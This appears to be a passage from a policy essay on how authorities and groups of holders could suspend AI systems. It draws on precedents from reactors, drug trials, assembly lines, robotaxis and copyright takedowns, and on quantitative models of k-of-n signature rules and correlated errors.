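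Successful petitions need checking too. Once the authority has suspended a model, nobody can observe what harm it would have done, so engineers would have to test a preserved copy in isolation. The authority should also record who lost access and for how long, which would start to provide the missing figures on the harm a needless suspension causes. To find missed hazards like the GM switch, it should check after every serious incident whether anyone had previously filed a petition, complained or warned the provider.

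Suppose an authority receives 1,000 requests to suspend AI systems and denies 900. It re-examines a random 200 of the denied requests and finds that 10, or 5%, described real dangers. That suggests about 45 among all 900, though the true number could plausibly be from 25 to 80. Tests on the 100 systems it suspended confirm the danger in 70. About 88% of the requests were therefore false alarms, close to the denial rate of 90%. But roughly 45 of the 115 dangerous systems reported, or 39%, kept running, and 30 of the 100 suspensions were unnecessary.

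## What happens when people can stop a system directly?

A worker at a Toyota factory can halt the assembly line, a firefighter in California can order robotaxis out of a street, and a photographer can get a website to remove a picture before any official has looked at the complaint. Someone who sends NHTSA a defect petition can only ask the agency to act. Nuclear regulators and drug companies also use weaker arrangements, in which outsiders can request or recommend a stop but somebody else decides.

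### Petitions to shut down a reactor

Anyone may ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The request is called a 2.206 petition, after the regulation that allows it. The reactor normally keeps running while a board of NRC staff reviews the petition and a senior official decides. The commissioners can choose to review that decision, but the petitioner can't appeal to them. Courts have generally refused to hear challenges to these decisions, as they do with NHTSA's.

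The petition has to request enforcement. According to the NRC's guidance, its staff handle safety concerns differently when they come without such a request.

The NRC almost never orders what petitioners want. It received 38 petitions in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and issued no orders in response. In its *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017), the NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended clearer criteria for reviewing and rejecting petitions, which suggests that petitioners could not easily tell what would count as a good one.

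Some petitions have helped expose real problems. In August 1995 the engineer George Galatis and a campaign group asked the NRC to suspend the licence of a reactor at the Millstone plant in Connecticut for 60 days. At each refuelling, the plant had been moving all of the reactor's hot fuel into a cooling pool, although its safety analysis assumed it would normally move only about a third. The NRC confirmed the practice. The petition did not directly stop the reactor, which closed for refuelling that November and never restarted.

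The NRC can act quickly. In March 1987 it learned that control-room operators at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to shut down a week later. That was an immediate danger that inspectors could check. Many petitions instead ask the NRC to reconsider a risk it has already accepted. For example, the NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* listed two petitions under consideration in July 2025, both from groups that campaign against nuclear power or particular plants. As one would expect, such groups and the NRC disagree about what is safe enough.

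### Committees that watch drug trials

In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians is allowed to know. It compares the groups during the trial and can advise the sponsor, the company or institute that funds the trial, to stop it. The sponsor makes the final decision, but ignoring the committee's warning would be hard to defend to regulators or in court.

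Pfizer followed such advice in 2006, while testing the cholesterol drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients. On 2 December the committee told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

A committee that looks at the data repeatedly is more likely to be misled by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing. If the committee checks once, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If it checks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time a result passes the threshold, that chance rises to about 14%.

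Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for early checks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a trial with five planned checks stops at check *k* if the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, exceeds

2.04 × √(5/*k*).

The first check requires a difference of 4.56 standard errors, which would occur by chance about five times in a million. The last requires 2.04, close to the ordinary threshold of 1.96. The risk of a false alarm stays at 5% over all five checks. Committees often accept weaker evidence when a drug seems to be harming people, which fits the earlier comparison of *C* and *D*.

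Even so, trials that stop early because a drug seems to work tend to exaggerate the benefit. Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, found 143 such trials, many of which were published without an explanation of how the decision to stop was made. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 of these trials with 424 that addressed the same questions and ran to the end. The relative risk in the trials that stopped early was on average 0.71 times that in the others. At that ratio, a drug that really cuts deaths by 20% (a relative risk of 0.8) would typically appear to cut them by 43% in a trial that stopped early (0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57). The exaggeration was largest in trials with few deaths or other events.

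Some statisticians object that this comparison is unfair because trials stop early when their results are unusually good, which leaves the best results out of the group that continues. The true exaggeration is probably smaller than Bassler and colleagues estimated, but unlikely to be zero.

A trial of the obesity drug Contrave shows how far early results can mislead. The trial counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. When a quarter of the planned total had occurred, there had been 35 among patients taking the drug and 59 among those taking a placebo. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so patients on the drug had done worse since the first count, with 55 events against 43. The early figures were supposed to stay confidential, but in 2015 the manufacturer, Orexigen, made them public in a patent filing, and its share price rose. The disclosure compromised the trial,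 which ended early.

Most of this research concerns trials stopped because the treatment appeared to work. There is much less evidence on how often committees stop trials over apparent harms that are due to chance, because hardly anyone would restart such a trial to find out.

### Cords on the assembly line

Toyota lets any worker on its assembly lines pull a cord, or now often press a button, when they notice a problem. A light and a tune alert the team leader, but the line keeps moving. The leader has until the car reaches the end of that workstation, usually less than a minute, to fix the problem or decide that it can wait. If the leader doesn't cancel the alert by then, the line stops until they have dealt with the problem.

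The best figures come from a Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina (1992) of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Each worker there pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Many of the others were presumably for real problems, such as a loose part or a missing bolt, that the leader could fix before the car moved on.

There seem to be no good figures on abuse. A worker who wanted a break could pull the cord, but the team leader would arrive within seconds and see that nothing was wrong. A more common worry is that workers will be afraid to pull it. Managers at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, were so reluctant to stop the line that, as one worker recalled, it kept running after a man had fallen into the pit. In 1984 the plant reopened as a joint venture with Toyota, which rehired most of the old workforce,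 gave them cords and soon built much better cars. But the joint venture also changed the training, the management and the way people worked together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cords alone.

### Stopping driverless cars in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a driverless-car company's permit immediately. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her 20 feet, as Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023) reports. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

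The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the agency acted mainly because the vehicles were not safe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise disputed this at first, but in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. The suspension therefore looks justified, although it came late. Like NHTSA, the DMV depends on companies for much of its evidence.

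The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it had to satisfy the DMV to get its driverless permits back. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. The suspension may not have been the only cause, since the business was also losing a lot of money.

### California's newer powers

California adopted rules in April 2026 that let its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) impose narrower restrictions, such as limits on a company's fleet size, speed or location, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the department had already halved Cruise's San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after one of the cars struck a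 fire engine, but the new rules set out these measures in detail.

In November 2026 the department imposed this kind of restriction on Waymo, the state's largest robotaxi company. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

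Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone and called the incidents "largely isolated". It also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That may be true of its driving overall, but an overall rate is weak evidence about the risk to a road worker in a closed lane. On the public evidence, the restriction was not a false alarm, since the cars had repeated a fault that Waymo had tried to fix. The restriction also left Waymo's service on ordinary streets running.

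Waymo then took its robotaxis off freeways in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Cruise had also paused its driverless cars nationwide within days of its suspension. So a regulator's narrow stop may lead to a much wider one, because the company doesn't want to defend using the same software elsewhere.

A company can contest an immediate suspension order, but only before the department that issued it. Under rules published by the California DMV, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the department's director or one of its employees, and the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. The DMV must lift the order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, but it has no deadline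 for deciding.

Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to act more directly, by sending a robotaxi company a message that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The official decides how long the order lasts and can extend it. Nobody reviews the message first, which makes sense when a robotaxi is heading towards a burning building. A city that disliked robotaxis could try to draw large zones and keep extending them, but the DMV says the power is for public safety incidents.

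There seems to be no published count of these messages or of any mistakes. Some departments may not have started using them, because a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official asks to join the system. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that San Francisco kept Waymo's cars away from parts of the waterfront in October during Fleet Week, a naval festival. But those restrictions are not evidence of how well the emergency power works, because transit officials planned them in advance, using lessons from a traffic jam on 4 July (KQED, *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*).

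Police officers have a weaker power. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, but the notice doesn't stop the car. The company must send it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous. After a traffic stop, the DMV may therefore learn of the complaint only from the company involved. Land Line reported criticism that the law did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to forward a notice. The DMV has since specified in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) that the company can lose its permit.

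### Copyright takedowns

Anyone who claims to own a copyright can have material removed from the internet without going to court. A 1998 US law protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material after receiving a valid notice. Most sites have good reason to obey even a bad notice, because ignoring a notice is legally risky and obeying a bad one usually does the site no harm.

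The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. The site must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Even a baseless notice can keep a page offline for two weeks or more, which may be long enough to keep a news story from getting attention.

TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that Google received a few dozen copyright takedown requests in 2008 and was processing two million a day by the time of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017). In a sample of requests to Google, nearly 5% targeted material that was not the work in question. Another 24% raised other doubts, such as whether the material was fair use, which lets people quote or parody a work without permission. If the sample was typical, Google was receiving almost 100,000 requests a day aimed at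 the wrong material.

The combined 28%, like a denial rate, doesn't measure false alarms, because a court might have sided with the sender in many of those cases. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects, fairly, that the sample consisted mostly of notices sent to Google, which may differ from those a small web host receives. Google's funding of the study is relevant too, since Google would benefit from weaker takedown rules, but it doesn't account for notices that named the wrong work.

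Large companies and individuals made different mistakes. According to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, the errors in automated notices were mostly misidentified works, while smaller senders more often had a weak claim. A better matching program would help with the first problem but not the second.

In the first half of 2021, YouTube's automated system for matching videos to copyrighted works made more than 722 million claims. These claims are not formal takedown notices, and many only redirect a video's advertising revenue. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won 60% of the disputes. A low dispute rate doesn't necessarily mean few errors. Some uploaders had no case, while others may not have known they could object or may have feared a lawsuit.

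The law also lets victims of a bad notice sue for damages, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented that the material infringed copyright. Courts have held that senders who sincerely believed their claim aren't liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. In more than 25 years, only a handful of senders are known to have paid. One was Diebold, a maker of voting machines, which had sent notices to internet providers hosting leaked emails about flaws in its products. A judge ruled against it in 2004, and it paid $125,000. In another case, the sender never appeared in court, and in 2015 the court awarded about $25,000 to the company behind WordPress and a student journalist whose interview had been taken down.

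The power to stop something directly can be used to hide a danger instead of ending it. Diebold sent copyright takedown notices to suppress evidence about its voting machines, which the public was relying on, although copyright was meant to protect artists and publishers.

### Comparing the five

| Arrangement | Who can trigger it | What stops, and for how long | Who reviews it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
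| Reactor petitions | Anyone | Nothing, unless the NRC orders it | NRC staff, before any stop | No orders from 38 petitions, 2013–2016 |
| Drug trial committees | Appointed experts, who advise the sponsor | One trial, usually for good | The sponsor, before the stop | Early stops exaggerate benefits |
| Assembly-line cords | Any worker on the line | The line, until they deal with the fault | The team leader, within about a minute | About 1 pull in 12 stops the line |
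| Driverless cars in California | The DMV; emergency officials | A permit or part of one, with no end date; an area, for as long as the official sets | The DMV itself, after an immediate order | Cruise and Waymo orders look justified; no count for areas |
| Copyright takedowns | Anyone claiming to own a copyright | One page or link, often for two weeks or more | A court, if somebody sues | 28% of sampled requests questionable |

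False alarms seem to be less of a problem where the person who can stop the system has seen the danger directly. A Toyota worker can see the loose part, and a monitoring committee has better data than anyone else. Many copyright notices, by contrast, come from software that matches titles or keywords, and nobody may have looked at the page. But good evidence is not enough, as the Contrave results show. The committees also need a threshold fixed in advance so that they don't overreact to a striking early result.

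A quick check before the stop takes effect also helps. Toyota's team leaders can keep the line running after most pulls because they are close by and know the work. The NRC also reviews petitions before acting, but much less urgently. It avoids nearly all false alarms because it orders almost nothing, which is a good result only if none of the petitioners had found a real danger.

Abuse seems to depend on who can use the power, whether it takes effect before review, and what the user stands to gain or lose. Anyone can file a reactor petition for free, and some petitioners would like to close every plant, but a bad petition mostly wastes the staff's time. Nearly anyone can also send a copyright notice, but these notices take effect before any independent review, can benefit the sender and rarely lead to a penalty. Monitoring committees are harder to exploit because sponsors choose the members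 and normally exclude anyone with a financial stake in the result. Firefighters gain nothing from sending robotaxis down another street.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Assembly lines and reactors differ in far more than who can stop them, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of a quick review from that of, say, training the people who pull the cord. The records also measure different things. The Toyota figure counts pulls that stopped the line, for example, while the copyright figure counts requests that researchers doubted.

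YouTube offers a closer comparison, because it gives different groups different ways to request the removal of a video. In the first half of 2021, it judged that about 8% of the videos reported through its public form were targets of abusive requests, compared with about 0.2% for tools open only to selected copyright owners. Both figures concern the same kind of complaint. However, YouTube gives the restricted tools to people it already has reason to trust, so the lower rate of abuse may have little to do with the tools. The figures also include only the abuse that YouTube noticed.

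## How many holders should have to agree before a system is stopped?

If 20 careful people could each suspend an AI system alone, they would keep stopping safe systems. Requiring three of them to agree would prevent nearly all of these false alarms and still catch most real dangers, as long as the 20 judge the evidence separately and respond quickly. The best number to require depends on how much harm a wrong stop does compared with a missed danger.

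### How strong the evidence has to be

The earlier rule for weighing false alarms against misses compared *p*, the probability that the danger is real, with the harm of each error. Once a system is running, a miss costs only the harm that a stop could still prevent. Call this *H*, after subtracting the disruption that even a justified stop causes. With *C* again as the cost of a needless stop, stopping is the better choice when

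*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a stop causes the same disruption whether or not the danger is real, *C* + *H* is the total harm the stop prevents, and the threshold is the disruption as a share of that harm.

Suppose the flaw in the hospital's chatbot would do $40 million of harm a day across all hospitals. If taking the whole model offline costs its users $10 million a day, a 25% chance that the flaw is real is enough to justify doing so. Switching off only the connection to patients' records might prevent the same harm for $400,000 a day, which a 1% chance would justify.

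The length of a stop matters when its costs and benefits grow at different rates. Suppose the provider can fix the flaw in three days, and a three-day stop prevents $120 million of harm. A 30-day stop prevents no more harm but costs ten times as much, so the probability that the flaw is real must be at least 10%, rather than 1%, to justify switching off the connection. Keeping the whole model offline for 30 days would cost $300 million, more than the harm prevented even if the flaw is certainly real.

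### One holder or several

Call anyone with the power to call for a stop a holder. Let *f* be the chance that a holder wrongly calls for one during a period, such as a week, when the system is safe. The holder refrains with probability 1 − *f*. If *n* holders decide independently, they all refrain with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false call is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If any one of 20 holders can stop a system, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one in a given week, the chance that at least one does so that week is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Together they would stop a safe system nine or ten times a year, although each holder would make a mistake only about once every two years.

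Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a stop takes effect only if at least *k* of the *n* holders call for it. Let *q* be the chance that any one holder calls. A particular group of *j* holders calls while the others refrain with probability *q*^*j* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *j*). Multiplying by the number of possible groups of that size, and adding up every size from *k* to *n*, gives

P(stop) = Σ (*n* choose *j*) *q*^*j* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* = *k* to *n*.

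For a safe system, *q* is the false-call rate *f*. For a dangerous one, *q* is the chance that a holder spots the danger, which is 30% in this example. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that one period in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Holders who must agree | Safe periods with a false stop | Dangerous periods with a stop | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 18% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |
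| 2 of 20 | 1.7% | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| 3 of 20 | 0.1% | 96.5% | 49% |
| 4 of 20 | 0.004% | 89.3% | 95% |

Over 1,000 periods, the first rule produces about 182 false stops and one correct one. The third produces about one of each.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows how to choose among such rules. Each additional signature prevents some false stops but adds some misses. It is worth requiring if the false stops it prevents, weighted by *C*, outweigh the misses it adds, weighted by *H*. With the numbers in the table, four signatures are best if *H* is between about a third of *C* and 13 times *C*. Three are best if *H* is between 13 and about 570 times *C*, two if it is between about 570 and 24,000 times *C*, and one if it is higher.

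In the hospital example, *H* is three times *C* for taking the whole model offline and 99 times *C* for switching off the records connection. With these holders, taking the model offline should therefore require four signatures, and switching off the connection should require three.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 18% false-stop rate is an instance of a problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive. Each estimate has a random, independent error and is as likely to be too high as too low. The person with the highest estimate therefore decides for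 everyone, and that estimate is usually too high.

Let *V* be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful, and let *F* give the probability that an error falls below a given size. The chance that at least one of *N* people takes a harmful action is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If the errors are normally distributed and the action's harm equals one standard deviation, a single person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

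Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when someone can undo the action, as with a suspension. They also describe the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block an action, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If all 20 holders in the earlier example had to agree, the chance of stopping a real danger would be 0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion.

They suggest that people share their evidence before acting, or require a higher estimate before they act, because one person's decision to act matters only if everyone else has held back. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. People could also accept a group decision, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with it. A *k*-of-*n* rule makes a group decision compulsory.

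*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse affects people who act on their first impression. Someone who wonders why nobody else has acted will hesitate. But if everyone hesitates, nobody can infer anything from the others' inaction, so the best strategy is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. If there are 15 people, each person's impression is right 75% of the time, and the action is equally likely to be good or bad, each should act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. The post's formulas imply about a 43% chance that somebody still takes the action when it is harmful, and about an 18% chance that nobody takes it when it is good. A majority vote works much better than this individual restraint, since it would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

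In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later tests are meant to catch them. A petition to suspend a model is similar, since an overconfident petitioner only starts a review. The curse is a much bigger problem when a holder can stop the system directly. Armstrong expects it to matter most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI combines all three. However, he was writing about people who launch technologies rather than people who stop them.

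Requiring agreement can also silence someone who is right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have kept dissent too rare. Ellsberg's case is a good argument for letting a lone researcher publish a warning or file a petition, but a weak one for letting that researcher switch off a model that hospitals use, because switching it off pre-empts the public debate that a leak would inform.

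### When everyone waits for someone else

People who share the power to stop something may each leave it to the others. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority reminded the public that anyone could press the button (The Nightly, *Escalator accident*) and ran a campaign to encourage it. When the same escalator injured another rider that summer, the person ahead pressed the button (WHDH, *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station*, 2026). Two accidents can't show whether the campaign made the difference.

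Game theorists call this kind of situation a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose acting costs a person *c*, and everyone loses *a* if nobody acts. If each person acts with probability *v*, acting and waiting are equally attractive when

*c* = *a*(1 − *v*)^(*n* − 1).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from waiting, which is *a* multiplied by the chance that none of the others acts. If *a* is ten times *c*, two people will each act 90% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1%. With 20 people, each acts only 11% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 9%.

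According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals are less likely to act in larger groups, but they typically don't find that the chance of anyone acting falls. Evidence from real emergencies is also more encouraging than the theory. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. More holders would therefore probably catch more dangers, though fewer than the independent calculation predicts. However, most holders would never see a chatbot's bad advice, whereas everyone on a street can see a fight.

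Requiring *k* of *n* holders to agree may make waiting more tempting. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) analyses a situation in which at least *k* people must volunteer, and those who do give something up even if too few others join them. The first holder to call for a suspension could likewise anger the provider and still not stop the system, because too few others agreed.

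Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. For harms such as deepfakes and fraud, the main obstacle was that nobody had clear legal authority to intervene, and for vehicles and robots it was mostly a lack of technical means. The finding therefore doesn't show that people were waiting for each other to agree. Because all the incidents involved harm, they also can't be used to estimate how many needless stops a broader power would have caused.

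### When holders make the same mistake

The table's figures are for holders who make mistakes independently. If all 20 rely on the same report and believe it, either all of them call for a stop or none does, so requiring three signatures has no more effect than requiring one. If the report raises a false alarm in 1% of safe periods and catches 30% of dangers, every *k*-of-*n* rule has those same rates, and only about 3% of stops respond to a real danger. Li and Hai prove more generally that a committee of fixed size behaves like a single member as the correlation between its members' errors approaches one.

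An occasional shared mistake can cause most false stops. Suppose the holders usually judge independently, but in one safe period out of 200 they all believe the same false report. The three-signature rule then produces a false stop in about 0.6% of safe periods instead of 0.1%, and the share of stops that are right falls from about half to one in seven. Requiring a fourth signature barely helps, because the fourth holder believes the report too.

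In June, Amazon and at least five other companies called officials before the government acted against Anthropic. If the others were repeating Amazon's finding, their calls added little evidence to Amazon's.

Unanimity can be a warning sign that the holders did not judge independently. If each of the 20 holders has a 30% chance of spotting a real danger, we would expect about six to call for a stop. If all 20 call for one at once, either the danger is unusually obvious or they are all relying on the same report.

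Holders who ask AI models to assess the evidence may get less independent advice than they expect. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. The underlying correlation between the errors of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. Asking the same model again added very little, because the correlation was typically close to one. For a very large committee whose members are each right with probability *p*, with correlation *ρ* between their errors, the chance that a majority is wrong approaches

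Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14% of the time, however many models vote.

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors, in one measurement from 0.36 to 0.26. That measurement used probes, which read a judgment from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.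 If that trend has continued, better models give each holder better advice, but a second model is less useful as a check on the first.

### What waiting for signatures costs

*H* shrinks while signatures are being collected, because a stop cannot undo harm already done. Suppose three officials sign one after another and each takes four hours. If the system does $1 million of harm in the first four hours and twice as much in each four-hour period as in the one before, waiting for all three signatures costs 1 + 2 + 4 = $7 million, compared with $1 million for one signature.

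Holders who work at the same time lose much less. Suppose each of 20 holders would take a day on average to recognise a danger and sign, but the times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). The first signature would arrive after 24/20 = 1.2 hours on average. The third would arrive after

24/20 + 24/19 + 24/18 ≈ 3.8 hours,

and the last after about 86. Requiring three signatures is therefore fairly quick if many qualified people are looking at the problem, while requiring all 20 is hopeless in an emergency.

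In the original example, requiring three signatures instead of one is usually better, despite the delay. Over 1,000 periods, it prevents about 181 false stops and delays the response to one real danger. The one-signature rule would be better only if that delay did more harm than about 181 needless stops. That is conceivable for an agent breaking into one company after another, but less likely for a chatbot that sometimes recommends the wrong drug.

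### The missing numbers

There seem to be no published figures for how often researchers, hospitals or regulators would wrongly call for an AI system's suspension, how often they would spot a real danger, how long they would take to sign, or how often they would make the same mistake as one another. Nobody has good estimates of *C*, *H* or the share of periods that are truly dangerous. Denial rates for vehicle and drug petitions don't measure how often calls are false, because a denied petitioner may have been right. Li and Hai measured correlations between AI models answering benchmark questions, not between people judging an emergency.

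These gaps matter because the results are very sensitive to some of the inputs. If each holder's false-call rate is 5% instead of 1%, the three-signature rule stops a safe system in 7.5% of periods instead of 0.1%, and only about one stop in 80 is right. An authority could estimate this rate by running drills in which holders judge a mix of dangerous and harmless cases without being told which is which. People are probably more careful when they know they are in a drill, so the authority should expect more mistakes in practice.

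## How could shared authority be designed?

In the most detailed study of how to suspend AI models, O'Brien and colleagues tell developers to settle in advance who should decide, but they call recommending an answer "out of scope for this piece".

One possible scheme would put an independent agency, like the one Rasser proposes, between the people who report dangers and the companies that run the models. The version below also borrows from Maldonado's proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act and British consumer law. Rules and numbers without a named source were made up for this example.

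### Who can file a petition

Anyone could petition the agency, including the researcher who found the flaw in the hospital's chatbot. The petition would have to state:

- which model and version the petitioner tested, if known
- the exact prompts, how many times the petitioner tried them and how often the fault appeared
- what harm could follow, and the narrowest measure that would prevent it
- when the petitioner found the fault, who paid for the work, and whether the petitioner would gain from a suspension

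Agency staff would run the prompts within ten working days. They would publish a reasoned answer within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The agency would expedite reports from accredited researchers, deployers such as hospitals, and employees of AI companies. It would start testing within 24 hours and decide within 72 hours, the time Rasser allows for an emergency review. Employees could send logs or internal documents instead of prompts, and the agency would not reveal their names to their employer.

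The fast lane would give a hospital researcher the kind of quick access that Amazon's chief executive had in June. But the agency would need staff at night and on weekends, and a well-known laboratory would get a quicker hearing than an amateur with better evidence. To reduce that unfairness, the agency could move any petition into the fast lane once a test reproduces a fault that could kill someone.

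### Britain's super-complaints

The agency could instead hear only from organisations that the government has approved. Britain does this with super-complaints, which let approved consumer groups complain about a whole market. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the competition regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, though it may decide to take no action. The UK Government's guidance in *Super-complaints* requires a group seeking approval to show that it is independent and experienced, and to disclose its accounts, sources of funding and directors' shareholdings.

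Insurance Post counted 17 super-complaints between 2002 and about 2018, or roughly one a year. A complaint from the charity Citizens Advice in 2005 set off the investigations into mis-sold payment protection insurance, and customers eventually got back £32.2 billion. Other complaints led to no action.

Regulators can answer complaints on time. The consumer group Which? complained about home and travel insurance on 23 September 2025, and the financial regulator responded 86 days later, according to HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint*. Complaints about the police follow different rules and can take much longer. One about the handling of stalking, filed in November 2022, had no outcome until September 2024, according to Kent Police. For similar complaints about the military police, UK Government (2023) rules require a progress report every 56 working days, so the complainant at least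 knows that the case is still active.

Since 31 December 2025, approved groups have also been able to complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online services. The UK Government's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) give Ofcom 30 days to decide whether a new complainant qualifies and another 90 to answer. The total is 120 days, the same limit that NHTSA often misses, though the clock stops while Ofcom waits for information it has requested. A complaint about a single service must also be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people, and a group can normally file only once every six months.

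These rules keep complaints few and suit slow problems such as mis-sold insurance. But a researcher who found a dangerous jailbreak would have to persuade an approved group to take up the case and then wait up to four months. The scheme therefore keeps ordinary petitions open to everyone and uses British-style vetting only to accredit researchers for the fast lane.

Approved consumer groups in Britain may not complain about markets in which their own trading arms do business. A similar rule would have excluded Amazon in June, although it was right about the bypass. A better rule would let interested parties use the fast lane but require a second team to reproduce the fault before the agency restricts anything. This would delay the response by some hours, but the better evidence would justify the delay.

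The British government can also withdraw approval from a group that uses complaints to gain a commercial advantage or files frivolous ones. In the AI scheme, a petitioner who hid a financial interest or knowingly sent false evidence would lose access to the fast lane for two years and pay a fine. An honest mistake would carry no penalty, because hospitals might otherwise not report their suspicions. Some dishonest petitioners would escape punishment by claiming to have been careless, as senders of bad copyright notices do. The agency could also publish how often its tests had confirmed each accredited petitioner's reports, so that a pattern of bad reports would be visible.

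### Time to repair the fault

After reproducing a fault, the agency would tell the provider in confidence and set a deadline for the repair. Maldonado takes this idea from software security, where researchers commonly tell a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Repairing a hosted model should take less time, because the provider can change it on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything.

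The scheme would give providers seven days to address most faults, 72 hours for a fault that could seriously injure someone, and no time if people were already being hurt. Even seven days may be too short for a permanent repair, since Anthropic took more than two weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier. A provider that needed longer could restrict the affected function in the meantime. Providers would have to preserve their logs from when they received the agency's notice.

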